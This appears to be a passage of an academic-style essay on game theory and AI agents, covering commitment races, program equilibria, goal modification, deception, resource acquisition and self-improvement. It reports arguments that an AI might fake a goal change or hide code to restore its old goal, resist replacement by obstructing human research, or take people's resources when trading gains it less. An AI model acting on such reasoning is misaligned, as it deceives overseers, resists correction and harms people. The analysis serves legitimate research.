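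Even where interests are mixed, information can help or harm the agents who receive it. In *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) studied two competing firms that choose how much to produce. They found that information given to both firms has positive value under some conditions and negative value under others.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change to what a player can observe would reduce its information and raise its expected payoff. This result is less sweeping than it sounds, because they measure information by a single number. They acknowledge that other economists rejected such measures for allowing information to have negative value even for an agent choosing alone. For example, a courier might exchange a detailed report on another driver's mood for a vague hint about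 which road he will block. The courier would have less information in total but more of the kind it needs. Their simulations of a market leader and a follower are more informative. When the follower saw the leader's move through a noisy channel, a little more information could help both, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense, depending on how noisy the channel already was.

### Threats and commitment races

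The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone who can't receive a threat has an advantage over someone who can. Suppose a man can do $100 of damage to a shop by spending $5, and demands $40 to leave it alone. An owner who believes the threat would lose less by paying. But if the man knows his message can't reach the owner, he has no hope of being paid and no reason to spend the $5.

The owner is safe only if the man knows that the message won't arrive. Otherwise he may send it, hear nothing and do the damage. Refusing messages may also fail to protect an agent that is good at modelling others, because it could work out what the man would demand without hearing from him. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie was partly meant to avoid this danger.

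A driver in Chicken can also gain by making the threat first. If he visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, worries that AI systems or the people in charge of them might do the same, for instance by committing as early as possible to carry out a threat if others reject their demands. Clifton takes the idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, who called it a commitment race. An agent in such a race has a reason to commit before it learns about its rivals. If it studies a rival first, it may find that the rival has already committed, and then its best option is to give way.

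The danger is that both drivers will commit. Suppose each must decide whether to throw away the steering wheel before knowing what the other has done. A driver who keeps the wheel will then see whether the other still has one, and swerve if not. If both keep their wheels, they play as before and each has an expected payoff of 2.

| | Other keeps the wheel | Other throws it away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wheel | 2 | 1 |
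| Throw it away | 4 | 0 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver throws the wheel away two times in three. They crash in four games out of nine and get an average payoff of about 1.33 each, so both would be better off if neither could commit. A worse crash would make them throw the wheel away less often. With a crash payoff of −10 instead of 0, they would do so only about one time in ten.

An agent that commits early also knows less about what it is committing to. Its rival may not be watching, so the commitment can't influence it, or the rival may have been about to swerve anyway. Clifton notes that greater transparency could help or harm. A country that monitors a rival closely can detect a doomsday device before it is ready, but the rival has more reason to build one if others will see it.

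Another reply is that agents can give up options gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe work on disarmament in games, where players take turns removing some of their own possible moves. Each checks that the other has done so before removing more. This can't always produce a good outcome, because one player may gain by stopping partway.

An agent could also try to remove the rival's reason to hurry by resolving that, whatever it learns about the rival, it will do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. A rival that believed this would gain nothing by committing first. But the agent would have to make the resolution believable, and two agents that both resolved to go straight would still crash.

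### Programs that read each other's code

The commitments in these examples cause crashes because they are unconditional. An agent that can predict the other player can instead make its commitment depend on what the other will do, which can allow cooperation that would otherwise fail. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs below.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
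|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once and choose for themselves, both defect and get 1, and a predictor again makes no difference. In a program game, Alice and Bob each submit a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004, and an equilibrium between the submitted programs is called a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative one works as follows:

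1. Alice submits a program that compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't.
2. Bob submits the same program.
3. Each program finds that the other is a copy, so both cooperate, and Alice and Bob get 3 each.
4. If Alice had submitted anything else, Bob's program would have defected, and she would have got at most 1. The same is true of Bob, so neither gains by changing programs.

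Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The copy test is also fragile, because both programs would defect if Bob's differed from Alice's by one character, even if he had written it with the same intention.

Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how its author wrote it. Two programs that each run the other and copy its choice never finish, because every simulation starts another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a probability of 1% and otherwise running the other program and copying its choice. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates outright, which takes 100 programs on average. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Against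 a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector averages 1.03 instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Other designs cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each use open-source AI to allocate $10,000. Both value each dollar spent on climate change at 2. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and, we assume, doesn't value cleaning the other town's. If both spend their money on streets, each fund gets 30,000 by its own measure. If both spend it on climate change, each gets 40,000. But if one spends on streets while the other spends on climate change, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If the programs could read each other's code, they might get both funds to spend on climate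 change. However, the programs would probably have different code because their causes differ, so the copy test would fail.

The results assume that Alice and Bob choose their programs rationally, and they don't show how an agent could learn to act this way by itself. Both players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run.

A conditional program would help in Chicken too. Suppose the agent's program predicts the rival's move and copies it, and the rival knows this. The rival gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and the agent also gets 3. The agent got only 1 when it was free to choose after seeing the prediction. The predictor was harmful in that case because the rival knew that the agent would give way.

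### Changing a goal to get a better response

An agent that can't publish a program may get the same result by changing what it wants. The predicting driver could come to prefer crashing to swerving alone, and to prefer both drivers swerving to driving straight while the rival swerves. It would then copy the rival's move because it wanted to. A rival that could see this would swerve, and the agent would get a payoff of 3 under its original goal.

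In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an advanced AI might change its goals for this kind of reason. This is an exception to Bostrom's claim that agents will usually try to keep their final goals unchanged. Omohundro had already noted one such case, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows it to others to deter attacks. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its new goal.

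In one example, an agent promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the agent gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice. If the agent visibly changed its goal so that it would hate to break the promise, both could benefit. Other agents might come to expect such changes and distrust any agent that could make itself honest but hadn't.

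An agent wouldn't always benefit from being honest, though. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, which is worth 10 to the agent. One who knows it is weak will destroy it, which is worth 0. One who isn't sure will only raid the fields, which leaves the agent with 8. (The numbers are invented.) If everyone knows that the agent can lie, nobody believes what it says about the castle, and it always gets 8. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is. The attacker will then take silence as a sign of weakness, so being easier to read lowers the agent's average from 8 to 5.

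Changed goals can also conflict. When two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. An agent that refused every demand backed by a penalty might be unable to buy coffee, since the barista withholds the coffee until the customer pays.

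The agent would do better still if it kept its goal but convinced others that the goal had changed. It might even change the goal sincerely and hide a virus in its own code to restore the old one later. Others would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many kinds of agent to work at proving that their goals have changed and to check themselves for hidden instructions to change back. Their argument consists of thought experiments, and whether it applies to real systems depends largely on how well one system can verify another's goals.

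### When deception evolves along with preferences

If a preference is useful to have, an agent can also gain by faking it. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) ask whether useful preferences can survive in a population whose members may evolve the ability to fake them. The members meet at random to play a game, and types that earn more become more common. Each type has a level of cognitive ability and a set of preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs. Higher cognitive ability takes more resources.

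When two players of different levels meet, the more capable one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If it fails, or if the players are equally capable, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

Except in special cases such as zero-sum games, a population can be stable only if its members reach the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff. Otherwise, a new type could enter and spread by acting like the others when it meets them but reaching the efficient outcome when it meets its own kind. In Chicken, the efficient outcome is that both players swerve, for a total of 6. They can sustain it if they prefer to go straight against anyone who won't swerve, much like the agent that changed its goal.

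Whether this lasts depends on how much effort deception takes. Let g be the most a player can gain by departing from the efficient outcome while the other sticks to it. Let kₙ be the cost of ability level n, and q(n, 1) the chance that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level. If players can punish each other, as they can in Chicken, the efficient outcome is stable exactly when

g ≤ min kₙ / q(n, 1), taken over all levels n above the first.

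In Chicken, g is 1, because a player who tricks the other into swerving gets 4 instead of 3. Suppose only the second level is worth considering, and players at that level deceive those at the lowest level half the time. If reasoning at the second level takes 0.6 off a player's payoff, the ratio is 1.2, so deception isn't worthwhile and everyone goes on swerving. If it takes off 0.3, the ratio is 0.6. A deceiver then has a net gain of 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 per game, so deceivers spread, and no population is stable.

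When everyone plays the same efficient action, the whole population stays at the lowest level of ability. This ability covers both deceiving others and seeing through them, so neither skill is worth the effort in such a population. But Heller and Mohlin assume that even these players see each other's preferences perfectly unless someone deceives them. If seeing preferences also took effort, some players might stop checking, and others could then exploit them without being any more able.

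Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so every outcome has the same total payoff and the players have nothing to cooperate on. In the stable population that Heller and Mohlin construct for this game, players of different abilities coexist. The cleverer ones win more often, but their extra ability uses up all their extra winnings.

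## How the gain changes as the agent improves itself and gains power

In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player keeps the same level of ability for life. An agent that can improve itself might become so much more capable than other agents that their actions hardly affect it. It would then gain less from predicting them.

### When others can no longer interfere

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. An agent has a plan worth 10. Others will block the plan with probability q, unless the agent predicts what they will do, in which case it can always get round them. The model costs 1, so the net gain from building it is

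10q − 1.

If q is 0.6, the net gain is 5. If the agent becomes powerful enough to reduce q to 0.05, the net gain is −0.5, so it should act without the model and accept an occasional failure.

But a more capable agent can also attempt larger plans, and it may need less effort to build the same model. With q at 0.05, the model is again worth building if the plan is worth 100 (a net gain of 4) or if the effort falls to 0.2 (a net gain of 0.3). The gain therefore disappears only if q falls enough to outweigh both the larger plans and the reduced effort.

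This calculation fits shared-world goals, where other agents matter only because they can help or hinder, but not goals with others as ends. The robot that had to choose between two acts for a person gained 3 by watching what the person chose, and it would gain just as much if nobody could stop it. More power would let it do more things for the person, which would give it more choices that depend on what the person wants.

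When an agent models others because it needs them to reach its goal, the effect of more power depends on whether the agent can replace them. A courier agent that needs a driver to carry its parcel can do without him once it can build and drive its own van. But a system that sells insurance still needs customers to decide to buy it, however powerful the system becomes.

### Taking and trading in a formal model

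Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that agents with many different goals will gather resources. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent gives each region's final state a score and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

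An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when such an agent would act there anyway. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that uses up no resources overall and produces some new ones. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but pay it back later. Suppose the resources from a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as

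improvement elsewhere > largest difference the region's state can make to the score.

Their example is a universe made of cells that each contain 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1001, and the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. Its best strategy is to burn all four of the people's cells and use the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. If it also wanted 1s in the people's region, it would leave at most one 0 there. Either way, people who liked the pattern 1001 would lose it.

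In the model, an agent that doesn't care about the people in a region trades with them only as long as it can't get more by taking what they have. Waser was more optimistic, arguing that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent could use the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, and would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. This is their reply to Tipler, who expected powerful agents to leave people alone because there are so many resources elsewhere.

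The theorems don't directly show what a model of other agents is worth, because they assume that the agent can already predict the results of its actions in every region, including regions where other agents live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this. To see what difference prediction makes, suppose, again with invented numbers, that people hold 90 units of a resource. An agent can trade for 30 units if it knows what the people want in return, or 20 if it has to guess. It can also take all 90, but has to use up some resources to overcome their resistance. The agent knows of two possible amounts and considers them equally likely.

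| Agent | Cost of taking | Best result with no model | Value of knowing what people want | Value of knowing how hard they will resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 or 90 | 20, by trading | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger | 50 or 90 | 20, either way | 10 | 10 |
| Dominant | 0 or 10 | 85, by taking | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the value of each kind of knowledge to an agent that lacks the other. The weak agent should trade and the dominant agent should take, whatever they learn about the people's resistance. The agent in the middle row should take if taking costs 50 and trade if it costs 90. If it knows which is true, it gets 40 or 20, an average of 30, compared with 20 if it doesn't know. So as an agent gains power, a model of other people can become more valuable before it becomes worthless.

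### Predicting a successor more capable than oneself

An agent that no longer has to predict existing agents may still have to predict the ones it creates. Suppose a program that calculates digits of pi has its own power supply and nobody can interfere with it, so its goal is self-contained. If it writes a better program to take over the work, its success depends on what that program does, so its goal now involves another agent as a means.

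Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent can't work out everything a successor will do, because that would require being as capable as the successor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, an agent might predict that its successor will achieve a goal without being able to predict the steps it will take. To do so, the agent needs to be sure what the successor's goal is and that the successor reasons well.

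Certainty about the successor's reasoning is hard to get. Suppose both agents act only on what they can prove, and the first wants to prove that everything its successor proves will be true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a statement P, it can prove P itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded in 2013, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes, that an agent can prove another's reasoning trustworthy only if the other uses a strictly weaker system. An agent that insisted on such a proof would have to make each successor a weaker reasoner than the last.

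*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) traces the difficulty to the need to approve every judgement the successor might ever make, which is harder than approving one particular action. The first agent could therefore let its successor think but not act, for instance by restricting which parts of the code it can rewrite. The first agent then has less to predict, but loses some of the benefit of a more capable successor.

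*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* offers a different solution. An agent that relies on its own logic must already believe that the logic leads to true conclusions, even though it can't prove this within the logic, so it can also trust others' proofs in that logic. This seems to remove the obstacle for an agent willing to trust what it can't prove, but the agent would still have to find out whether its successor follows the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes changing the logic. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in certain ways, and presents two logics that avoid this.

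An agent could also accept good odds instead of a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. These results limit self-improvement but don't rule it out, since an agent can stick to changes it can assess. Testing successors and keeping those that score well is also risky, because the score may measure something slightly different from the system's objective. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how true performance can then fall even if the system's goals never change.

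### Whether an agent should fear its own improvements

A successor that reasons perfectly could still turn against the agent that made it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) uses an economic model to argue that an AI might avoid some kinds of self-improvement for this reason. In his model, each agent can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength but can use resources to gain it. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will become stronger than all humans and take everything they have.

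Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI can foresee that such a specialist would become stronger than itself and take its resources, leaving it unable to make paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It may still create AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they don't gain strength and it can withhold resources from them. Since the paperclip AI stays weak, it has to trade with people for resources.

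Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could make its specialist want to hand over the resources it acquires. He argues that the specialist might never be certain that it had enough power or that it would not be needed again, so it would keep running and use up resources that could have become paperclips. He leaves open a more serious objection, that an AI might be able to increase its own strength while keeping its original goal. It would then have no separate specialist to fear and could take everything.

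Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to make the argument without Gans's assumptions. He thinks an improved AI could threaten the original even if it were the same program with further training. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paperclips and came to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. It then trains an improved version with the same rewards. The new version finds that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the original wanted bent metal and would regard the new version as a rival.

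AI systems have already learned the wrong goals in this way. Salib describes one trained in a game where it used keys to open chests. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys during training, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Other kinds of self-improvement may be safer, but Salib sees problems with them too. An AI could make exact copies of itself without more training. But if its goal is to be the one that bends as much metal as possible, each copy will have the same goal for itself and compete with it for metal. Running on faster hardware would carry less risk, though the AI might have to build a chip factory first, and people would probably notice.

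Salib expects AIs to become able to recognise these dangers first, then to improve themselves, and only later to control what their successors want. He points out that most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody knows how to give an AI reliably safe goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans may still continue to improve them.

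But an AI that fears its successor might still decide to build it. Suppose the AI can achieve 10 alone, 100 with a loyal successor and 0 with a disloyal one. If it cares only about the average result, it should build the successor whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds 10%. If people are about to replace the AI, so that it can expect to achieve only 1 alone, a chance above 1% is enough. Salib thinks people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, but he argues that this gives AIs a reason to obstruct human research.

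An AI deciding whether to build a successor can gain a lot from modeling it. Suppose the AI can achieve 10 by itself, while a loyal successor would achieve 100 for it and a disloyal one 0. If the successor has a 10% chance of being loyal, the AI gets 10 on average whether or not it builds the successor. If it could predict the successor's loyalty perfectly, it would build only a loyal one, and its average would rise to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, a gain of 9. Imagining itself in the successor's place may not help the AI much with this prediction, because it is building the successor to think better than it does.

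### Agents too far away to meet

An agent that controls everything within its reach may still care about places it can never reach. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that such an agent has a reason to learn what distant agents value, even though neither can affect the other.

His argument starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people who reason in similar ways each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the player $5. If n of the others cooperate, a player gets 2n dollars by cooperating and 2n + 5 dollars by defecting, so defecting always seems better. But each player gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates.

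Since the players reason alike, a player who decides to cooperate has some evidence that the others will do so too. On this view, a player should cooperate if

E[n | I cooperate] − E[n | I defect] > 2.5.

With 19 other players, this means that one's own cooperation must make each of the others about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many agents that reason alike. In his example, an agent wants to reduce suffering but lives where there is hardly any left. It can reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 by its own standards, or build a flourishing society with art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Somewhere else, an agent that cares about art may live in a world full of interesting things and suffering. If the first agent promotes art, this is evidence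 that agents like the second will help reduce suffering.

The agent can't observe the distant agents, so it has to infer what they value from how evolution and culture tend to shape minds. Oesterheld thinks a rough idea may be enough, because the agent doesn't have to help any particular species. If the values of distant agents cover a wide range without large gaps, a small mistake means helping slightly different agents, but if they form a few tight clusters, the agent could miss them all and help nobody. He expects more intelligent descendants of humanity to be better at working out what others value, so self-improvement could increase the gain from modelling others for this kind of goal.

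An agent with local goals has little or no reason to model distant agents in order to cooperate with them. A courier that cares only about parcels in one village gains nothing from what a distant agent does elsewhere. Oesterheld also requires that cooperating agents care about the state of the world and not just their own actions, that others can work out what they value and have the power to help, and that everyone gains from the compromise.

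Oesterheld's argument also depends on the disputed premise that an agent should consider what its choice reveals about the choices of similar agents, as well as what its action would cause. In causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would cause. Helping distant agents can't cause them to do anything, so an agent that follows this theory has no reason of this kind to help. Oesterheld mentions a survey in which about 30% of philosophers sided with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem, the best-known test of the dispute, and about 20% took the opposing view.

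Even if this premise is right, Oesterheld points out that knowing too much about other agents can undermine cooperation. Suppose a postal worker in Hofstadter's game can predict the players' choices almost perfectly and tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her little further evidence about theirs, so she does better by defecting. If he tells everyone what the others will do, they all have the same reason to defect. Players can avoid this by committing to cooperate before they hear any predictions. An agent that hasn't committed should want to know what distant agents value but not what they will choose.

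In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) raises what may be the main objection. An agent's choices may correlate much more closely with those of agents that share its values than with those of agents that don't. If the agent that wants to reduce suffering decides to help the art lovers, its decision may mainly be evidence that others who want to reduce suffering will also help art lovers. It would then have evidence that its own side is making sacrifices, but little evidence that the art lovers are doing anything in return.

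How much this matters depends on how much the two sides can gain. Suppose each side has the same number of agents, and each agent that helps sets its own cause back by 1 unit and advances the other side's cause by 100. If one agent's decision to help raises the chance that each other agent on its side helps by *a* percentage points, and the chance for each agent on the other side by *b* points, its cause gains on average when 100*b* > *a*. This holds even if *b* is only a fiftieth of *a*. But if each helper advanced the other cause by only 2 units, *b* would have to be more than half of *a*. An agent would need to know how distant agents make decisions, as well as what they value, to estimate *a* or *b*.
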